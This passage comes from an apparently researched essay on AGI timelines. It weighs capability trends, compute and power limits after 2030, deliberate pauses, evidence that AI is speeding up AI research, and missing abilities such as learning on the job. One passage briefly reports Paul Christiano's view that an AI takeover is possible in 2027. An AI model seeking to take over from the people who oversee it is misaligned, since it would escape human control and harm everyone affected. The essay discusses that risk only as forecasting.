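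These figures show fast progress from a much lower starting point. METR's curve, fitted to the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. That rate is close to the trend on METR's tests, although the level is far below 16 hours. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. Two points are weak support for a curve, and 80% success lies well outside their range. Still, the pattern suggests that agents got much better at hard tasks they used to fail but not much more reliable on short ones. On METR's own suite, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

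Naam reaches a similar view from the fuller data. He estimates an 80% horizon on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. Forecasters had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because experts are faster in their own field than METR's testers were. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But these are not fixed tests, and researchers probably hand over harder work as they come to trust their agents, which would hide some of the improvement.

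The low starting level matters less to the argument than the growth rate. Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a working year, both at 80% success, takes 12.9 doublings. That would happen by early 2031 if each doubling took four months, and by the spring of 2034 if each took seven. But if the 80% horizon on real work kept growing as slowly as the rough calculation suggests, it would take about 20 years, and the forecast would be wrong. One of the most useful things to watch is therefore whether reliability on real tasks starts to rise as quickly as benchmark scores, which seven months of data from one company can't yet settle.

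Work that depends on judgement is even harder to place on the trend. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a normal part of its staff's job, and the staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result shows how fast models are improving, because nobody has comparable results for earlier models.

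METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software at areas including self-driving and ordinary computer use, in some cases with less robust data. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas, but time horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Since strong AGI has to match people across all cognitive tasks, its date depends on the areas where AI is weakest. If the horizon in some area is a thousandth of that in software and grows at the same rate, AI needs ten more doublings there. That moves the mid-2029 result to late 2032, and the late-2031 result to 2037.

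## Limits on computing power after 2030

Extending the capability trend into the 2030s assumes that AI companies can keep increasing the inputs that produced it, above all computing power. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). If the trend continues, the largest run of 2030 will take about 10²⁹ FLOP, and *AI in 2030* found nothing that would clearly prevent this.

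Five more years of growth at the same rate would require another 1,000- to 3,000-fold increase in computing power. Few technologies have grown this fast, even briefly. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* gives peak growth rates of twofold a year for mobile phone adoption and 3.3-fold a year for genome sequencing.

Training compute has also grown faster than the resources it depends on. *AI in 2030* estimates that installed AI chip capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, training costs about 2.5-fold and the power demands of the leading systems 2.1-fold. Companies have partly closed the gap by using a larger share of the world's chips for each training run, but that share cannot grow indefinitely. In 2025 a leading run used about 2.5% of installed capacity. If runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year and capacity 2.3-fold, a single run will need a third of the world's AI chips by mid-2029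 and all of them by early 2031. If capacity instead triples every year, a run will not need all of them until late 2034.

Companies have also let training runs last longer. Epoch AI found that their length had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and projected that it would reach nine months around 2027, and that runs longer than nine months would make little economic sense. If runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 4.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Most public figures on these limits come from Epoch AI, so an error in its methods could affect several of them at once.

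### Money

Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The big cloud companies' investment has been growing about 70% a year, and the leading AI developers' spending on compute has grown faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

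Anthropic and OpenAI can increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole only while they use a small part of its chips. Together they used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with a combined 20% share and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the world's total.

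Keeping up the fourfold pace would then require worldwide investment to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. If investment were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach at least $8 trillion in 2030 and $16 trillion in 2031, nearly 16% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It expects compute growth to slow within a few years, perhaps from 2029, but not to stop suddenly. Even if investment stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years.

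Revenue has grown faster than expected, which weakens the argument for an early financial limit. *AI in 2030* assumed that AI companies' revenue would triple each year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). By then, lenders had also funded data centres well ahead of revenue, providing nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion. Google or the chip company Broadcom backs most of that debt, having promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without such backing, at 8.5% interest.

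Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the first limit in the near term. This does not settle whether it will become a limit later, because lenders who can supply $50 billion to one company may not be able to supply $8 trillion a year to the industry. The cloud companies are already close to spending all the cash their businesses bring in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the combined investment of five of them would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

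### Chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI processor. The computing capacity they add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

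More money can't quickly raise this rate, because bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates the delay at each scale. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A new data centre takes one to two years to build, and a large power plant takes two to three. Once a single developer needs about $300 billion of compute, the industry has to build new chip factories, which takes four to five years. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer projects also delay their decisions.

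Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. At the growth rate of the time, 2.2-fold a year, it would have $300 billion worth in mid-2029, or about a year earlier if its compute triples annually. The 2.2-fold rate would give it a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times delay this to about 2035. Factories begun in 2026 would open in 2030 or 2031, so the industry would have to start building well before it knew whether AI would earn enough to pay for them.

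The estimate may be too pessimistic. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI concedes that the effect could be much smaller. OpenAI's spending has since grown threefold a year, faster than the estimate assumed. But the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that companies could then afford more chips than were available.

### Electric power, data and research staff

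The capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. If that demand then grew 2.1-fold a year, it would reach 160 to 650 gigawatts by 2035. A local power supply could support only 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Decoder's report on Epoch AI's 2024 study, so companies would have to spread the largest runs over several sites.

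In April 2025 Epoch AI considered power the most likely obstacle to larger AI supercomputers by 2030, ahead of chips and money, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Todd estimated that AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and that another tenfold increase would take 40%. At 2.1-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about three years, which puts the limit around 2031. This date is rough because new power stations or more efficient chips could delay it.

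The case that a shortage of data will limit compute is weaker. Training datasets for language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, and *AI in 2030* finds that developers could run out of public text before 2027. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that modern "sparse" models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text, need even more text. By its estimate, a 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP model trained in 2026 would ideally use 400 trillion tokens, or word fragments, while Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023. But developers can repeat the same text several times with little loss, and AI can generate training material in fields where a program can check the answers. These substitutes help least with work that nobody can check quickly, so a shortage of data could hold back some abilities without limiting compute.

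Research staff may also run short. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in early 2025. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and Todd thought steady progress might require the research workforce to double every one to three years. He expected this growth to slow in the early 2030s. This date is the least certain of those given here because it is hard to say who counts as a researcher.

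### "This decade or bust"

Todd concluded that AI progress will probably either produce AGI by around 2030 or slow markedly. If AI can help substantially with its own development before the limits take effect, it can pay for more compute and replace scarce researchers. If it can't, growth in compute and staff slows between 2028 and 2032, and the chance of AGI in any given year falls. He put the odds at about even, though his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day.

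Patel made the same argument in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), under the slogan "this decade or bust". He wrote that training compute cannot keep growing more than fourfold a year after 2030, whether the limit is chips, power or the share of the economy that goes into training. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easiest improvements. He immediately softened the slogan, saying he meant that the chance of AGI arriving in any given year would be lower, not that AGI would never come.

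A limit on computing power after 2030 can push back the median date for strong AGI without changing the forecast for earlier years. Suppose the yearly chance of strong AGI, if it has not arrived before, is 12% from 2027 onwards. The chance that it has still not arrived after n years is 0.88ⁿ, which falls below one half during the sixth year, so the median is 2032. If the yearly chance instead drops to 3% from 2031, the forecast is the same until the end of 2030, but the median moves to 2036.

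| Chance of arrival by the end of | 12% every year | 12% to 2030, then 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 40% |
| 2035 | 68% | 49% |
| 2040 | 83% | 56% |
| 2050 | 95% | 67% |
| **Median date** | **Mid-2032** | **End of 2036** |

The limit moves the median four and a half years later. It matters even more if strong AGI hasn't arrived by January 2031. The new median would then be mid-2036 if the chance of arrival were 12% a year, but late 2053 if it were 3%.

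These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Nobody has measured either yearly chance, and a real slowdown would be gradual. The effect also depends heavily on the forecaster's view of the years before 2031, so people who agree about chips and power can still disagree about whether the limit matters. If the yearly chance before 2031 is 16%, the median falls at the end of 2030 and the limit doesn't move it. If it is 8%, the same drop to 3% moves the median from spring 2035 to late 2042.

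If the yearly chance fell to 3% from 2031, Patel's even odds by the end of 2032 would require a 47% chance by the end of 2030. Yet he found it hard to see how, within the next few years, AI could learn on the job as people do. His median is more consistent with his slogan if the yearly chance falls less steeply than "bust" suggests.

### Progress with less new compute

Better algorithms could keep AI improving after compute growth slows. If training efficiency continued to triple each year and training compute stopped growing, effective compute would grow a little less than half as fast. *METR Time Horizons* offers some support, pointing out that time horizons grew much faster in 2024 and 2025 than before, although compute costs did not. It estimates that two years of the faster growth would bring forward about two years' worth of ordinary progress at no extra cost. But this may have been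 a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, and nobody can plan when another will come.

The usual answer is that researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They have to test ideas in experiments, and some ideas only prove themselves at large scale. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this into a model. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A:

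Y = F(A × C)

The algorithms in turn improve at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments, E, and on how hard new ideas have become to find:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower compute growth therefore slows progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

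Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizons rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, flattening somewhat at the top. The researchers do not consider two families decisive.

In OpenAI's own spending plans, compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that AI will reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

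The baseline is the old seven-month doubling time, and slower compute growth causes less delay on the recent, faster trend. For example, suppose compute growth halves at the start of 2029. With a seven-month doubling time until then, the estimated date for an 80% horizon of one working year moves from October 2031 to the summer of 2034. With a four-month doubling time, it moves only from June to November 2029, because most of the growth happens before the slowdown. The main question is therefore whether AI gets close to human level before the slowdown begins.

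A slowdown in compute growth would most affect forecasts for the early 2030s. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development, assuming compute growth and algorithmic progress continue at current rates. If compute growth slowed in 2029 or 2030, that date would move later.

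AI might also do research and get more out of existing chips. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assumption, because in their model only compute limits algorithmic progress, and adding researchers, human or AI, has no effect. If a shortage of good ideas also limits progress, AI could help supply them, and the limit on computing power after 2030 would matter much less.

### Deliberate slowdowns

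Companies and governments can also slow AI down on purpose, however many chips are available. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and held back its largest planned run until the 28th (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). In late September it said it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and by early December he had published a second essay with a five-part proposal for legislation. By then OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so its pauses appear to have delayed the company by weeks or months.

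Delays of that length hardly affect a forecast for 2032. A year-long pause across the industry could affect it considerably, depending on what else stopped. In the example with the limit in 2031, suppose nobody can build strong AGI during 2028. If the pause also delays the limit by a year, the median moves from the end of 2036 to the end of 2037. If the limit still arrives in 2031, the pause removes one of the four years with a high chance of success, and the median moves to early 2041. If only training paused, the median would probably be earlier than that, because companies could keep building data centres and use the extra chips afterwards.

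Some forecasts, such as the AI Futures Project's, assume no deliberate slowdown. By the end of 2026 the chance of one was harder to dismiss than a year earlier, because the largest developers had shown they would stop training runs over safety concerns, at least for a few weeks.

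## AI that speeds up AI research: the argument for a date before 2032

Growth in computing power may slow around 2030, but AI companies could quickly increase another input, the research done by their own models. If AI does enough of the research, each generation of models helps to build the next one sooner, and human-level AI could arrive years earlier than it would at the past rate of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that in some economic models, this feedback compresses many years of progress into months.

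### How the loop works

AI research consists of thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. When AI takes over part of this work, usually the coding, researchers can test more ideas each month, so they find better algorithms and train a better model sooner. That model can take on more of the research, such as designing experiments, which speeds up progress again. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement, although some reserve the term for AI that designs its own successor without human help.

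The growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the shortage of chips for experiments both work against the feedback loop. A company with ten times as many researchers but no more chips would not make ten times as many discoveries.

Adding research labour L, human and AI, to Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model of a compute slowdown gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ × L^α

As before, A stands for the efficiency of the algorithms, E for experiment compute and β for the rising difficulty of new ideas. The new term α measures how much extra research labour (L) helps, and is small if researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips. Once AI does nearly all the research, we can assume for simplicity that L grows in proportion to A, since better algorithms make better AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(α−β) × E^λ.

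With a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if α is greater than β. If α is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before when β is 0.4, and about 15% more when β is 0.7. AI still speeds up research in the second case, but the boost fades unless the company keeps buying chips. A faster pace today could therefore occur in either case.

While people still do much of the research, even much faster programming speeds up overall progress only modestly. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is one part of the labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80%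 of progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

### Companies' figures on AI doing their research

Until November 2026, most of the evidence came from the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day into its software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure overstates the real gain.

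Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the eightfold rise means for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every idea needs a fixed amount of code. Instant coding would then only double their code output, because the other half of their work would still take as long. An eightfold rise suggests either that other work is less of a bottleneck or that people are writing more code for each idea. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. The assumption can fail, according to a comment under Kwa's note, when a team can test product ideas faster but finds good ones about as often as before.

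Anthropic also rates how much of its research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company, which used its own models to help produce the figures, puts the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. According to Zvi, who writes an AI newsletter, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

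The largest estimates of the speedup come from asking employees. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had already written in May that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In METR's own survey, summarised in its *Featured Research*, 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the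 value of their work, and METR doubts even this lower estimate.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's investigation was the first to let outsiders compare such claims with a company's internal data. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces the report in German.

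Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, figures on training compute and headcount, and internal documents about research AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and met frequently with two researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

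METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff who worked on the project held this view, but some disagreed.

The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 when it released a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to newer models that the public cannot use. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, so a few recent data points noticeably affect the estimate.

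METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the report to AI, but called this estimate very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and rarely made important contributions alone, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

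METR found no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would be a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months. This finding matters most for the loop because it bears on whether the speed-up can continue. It is also one of the least secure, since METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more information.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from a report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its general conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even the full evidence allowed several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations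 were very unsure how to fit it together.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable if the feedback loop is real, but the redactions leave the public case for the 80% share much weaker than the case for the acceleration itself. Anyone with the benchmark scores can calculate that progress got faster, but working out how much of the change came from AI requires knowing what else changed inside the company.

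### From a faster pace to a date in 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used it to forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They first estimated that the part of the speed-up that comes from AI was 1.7 times the historical pace. This fits METR's numbers, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

To speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, researchers must become much more than 1.7 times as productive. Suppose better algorithms account for 70% of progress, and AI does not speed up the rest. The overall pace is then 0.3 + 0.7a, where a is the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so a must be 2 for the overall pace to reach 1.7. If algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of research labour, because experiments still need chips, researchers must become about four times as productive. On the same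 assumptions, the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported would produce an overall pace of 2.7, near the top of METR's range.

The result surprised the group. Even its most aggressive forecast from August, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The speed-up was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

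| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to work on | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up that comes with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
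| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's own model that show a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first four methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates would be too late if the loop continued to strengthen. The last method includes it. When the group also required its model to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date became later than February 2027, because the remaining runs were growing more slowly.

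The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks, because most of them depend on Anthropic's 2026 data, and several use either METR's estimate or the staff's reports of their own productivity. If these inputs are too high, most of the dates are too early.

Filtering the model also treats the measured speed-up as a fact, although METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3. Suppose METR was four times as likely to find a doubling if the true AI-driven speed-up was at least 1.7 than if it was lower. Someone who began with the model's 4% probability of a speed-up that large should then raise it only to about 14%. Stopping at 14% would put too much trust in a model that its authors now think was wrong, though they have not worked out where. Still, a result that was very unlikely under the model is some reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model.

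### A worked example

Suppose strong AGI was five years away in November 2026 at the old pace of progress, which would put it in November 2031. Five years at that pace is about as much progress as separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, by Todd's estimate of the growth in effective compute.

If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and the factor never changes, five years of progress take 60/1.7, or about 35 months. If the part above 1 doubles every d months, the pace after t months is

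1 + 0.7 × 2^(t/d)

and the progress made by month T is the sum of this pace over all the months until then:

T + (0.7 × d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

Setting this equal to 60 gives the waiting time. When d is 5 months, T is about 16 months.

| What happens to the part of the pace above 1 | Time for five years of progress | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives no speed-up | 60 months | November 2031 |
| It starts at 0.7 and halves every 12 months | 49 months | December 2030 |
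| It stays at 0.7 | 35 months | October 2029 |
| It doubles every 10 months | 22 months | September 2028 |
| It doubles every 5 months | 16 months | March 2028 |
| It doubles every 3.3 months | 13 months | December 2027 |

The last rate comes from the two speed-ups that Lifland and colleagues used, 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. The part above 1 rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months.

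Whether the speed-up grows matters more than how large it is now. If progress starts at 1.3 times its normal pace, the bottom of METR's range, and the amount above 1 doubles every 5 months, five years' worth of progress takes 21 months. At a constant 3 times the normal pace, the top of the range, it takes 20 months. Evidence about how the speed-up grows in the year after October 2026 is therefore much more useful than knowing whether it was 1.5 or 2 that month.

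The fast cases also require a pace that nobody has observed. With a doubling every 5 months, AI progress has to reach nearly eight times the old pace by March 2028, and α has to stay well ahead of β until then. A date before 2032 requires a much smaller speed-up. A constant speed-up of 1.7 times brings the date forward by two years, and a speed-up that soon fades still brings it forward by 11 months.

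### From an AI researcher to strong AGI

The time from a superhuman AI researcher to strong AGI depends on how quickly such a system could develop the abilities it lacks. Kokotajlo, replying in 2025 to Patel's doubts about learning on the job, expected that ability to come soon after AI had automated coding. His reply is persuasive if learning on the job is an ordinary research problem that faster research solves sooner, but weaker if progress depends on data that companies can only collect slowly, by having AI do real jobs for months.

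Lifland and colleagues expect the second step to be short. They give roughly even odds that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. If it does, and the superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027, the two milestones would be at most a year apart.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, reached a similar conclusion. In November 2026 he lectured for three days on the state of AI and then discussed it with Patel on a podcast. Zvi summarises his forecast as very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, or between about May and November 2027. Christiano called for a pause until researchers had made much more progress on security and on keeping AI's aims in line with people's.

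His forecast that an AI takeover is "possible" in 2027 implies a substantial chance that AI will have most of the abilities of strong AGI that year, because it would need them to take over. The forecast doesn't give a median date for strong AGI, since a "possible" takeover could have a probability well below 50%.

Zvi accepts the same evidence but is somewhat more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He adds that small differences in the rate of acceleration change the date a lot, as in the worked example.

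### Evidence against a strong loop

Some of the acceleration had causes other than AI's help with research. Claude Mythos Preview accounts for much of the jump in early 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as reporting, after interviewing the people behind that model's advances, that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic's statement predates METR's report but fits its finding that other causes mattered in late 2025, before AI's share grew. An earlier acceleration also had a different cause. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. AI progress can evidently speed up because of a new training method and continue at the new rate without any feedback loop.

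METR lists the possibility that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. That would make the recent pace look faster by comparison, and it would fit Naam's view that the company was partly catching up.

The acceleration may also be narrower than "AI progress" suggests. Anthropic's index covers tasks with checkable answers, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that it contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's version. Those skills matter most for starting the loop, so the choice is sensible, but they may be improving faster than the rest. Test scores can also overstate how well AI performs these tasks in practice. In a March 2026 study included in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

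Naam's finding that reliability grew slowly in OpenAI's real research work supports this doubt. His data run to the same month as METR's estimate, so METR's report is not more up to date. Both findings can be true if AI speeds up research by doing many short tasks under supervision, but then people remain the bottleneck for longer than the AI Futures dates allow.

Choosing what to work on is probably the hardest part of AI research to automate. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that its judgement about which goals to pursue still had large gaps. In the typical run of Lifland and colleagues' filtered model, however, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. Neither claim rests on a public test of research taste.

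Other researchers doubted that the loop was strong enough to sustain itself. In July 2026, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented a paper modelling that question, listed in METR's *Notes*. In September, Cunningham and his co-authors judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough. METR's report, published about two months later, did not refute this judgement because it estimated how much faster progress had become. A self-sustaining loop depends on how α compares with β, and the public version of the report estimates neither.

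Anthropic's own finding from September has held up less well. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 that month, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 but did not find a sustained doubling. By November the newest internal models had raised the estimate to 1.9, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, according to Zvi. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration before they saw the data, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the finding.

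Almost all the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from companies with a stake in the answer. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing for what could be the largest share offering in history, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. A company is worth more to investors if its products are improving twice as fast as before. But Anthropic also had reasons to want a lower estimate, since rapid acceleration brings more scrutiny and could trigger stricter duties under its own policy. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models. These incentives make it hard to tell which way the published evidence is biased, and the redactions prevent outsiders from finding out.

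## Abilities still missing: the argument for a date after 2032

Faster research helps most with problems that researchers already know how to state and check. Some people accept that AI is speeding up its own development but still expect strong AGI after 2032, because they think it requires abilities that progress on well-specified tasks won't produce. Their argument makes four claims: human-level work requires certain abilities, above all lasting learning from experience; current systems lack them; scaling up today's methods won't supply them; and a new method takes more than six years to get from an idea to a working system, which from late 2026 means 2033 or later.

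The argument holds only if all four claims are true. AI could lack the ability today and still gain it well before 2032 if scaling turns out to be enough or a new method matures in three years.

### Learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel made the best-known case that AI still lacks an ability humans have. He had spent more than 100 hours building language-model tools to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays for his show. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, even though the tasks are short and consist entirely of text. A model may start out better than an average person, he argued, but it does no better on its hundredth transcript than on its first, whereas a human editor notices what works, learns what the audience likes and improves.

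Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who has never held a saxophone either. Nobody will learn to play this way, however good the instructions become, and Patel thinks people who keep rewriting a prompt are teaching AI in the same way. Zvi reports a better experience in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, saying that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem is solved. Both can be right, because it is easier to write instructions for a fixed routine than for an editor's taste.

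Models do learn within a session. After Patel rewrote several of a model's paragraphs, its next suggestions were good, but when the session ended it lost what it had learned. Some tools compress a long session into a written summary, which preserves only part of it. The coding tool Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

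Patel's essay gave even odds to each of two forecasts. By 2028, AI would do a small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts and invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. By 2032, it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand Patel's preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. He chose 2028 because AI's use of computers reminded him of language models at the time of GPT-2, and GPT-4 had followed four years later. He chose 2032 because GPT-1 had come out seven years before he wrote, and another seven years seemed long enough to find a way for models to learn on the job.

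The same essay therefore argues for AGI in about 2032 rather than within a year or two. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. But he expected a sudden jump in value once models could learn on the job, because copies doing different jobs could pool what they had learned.

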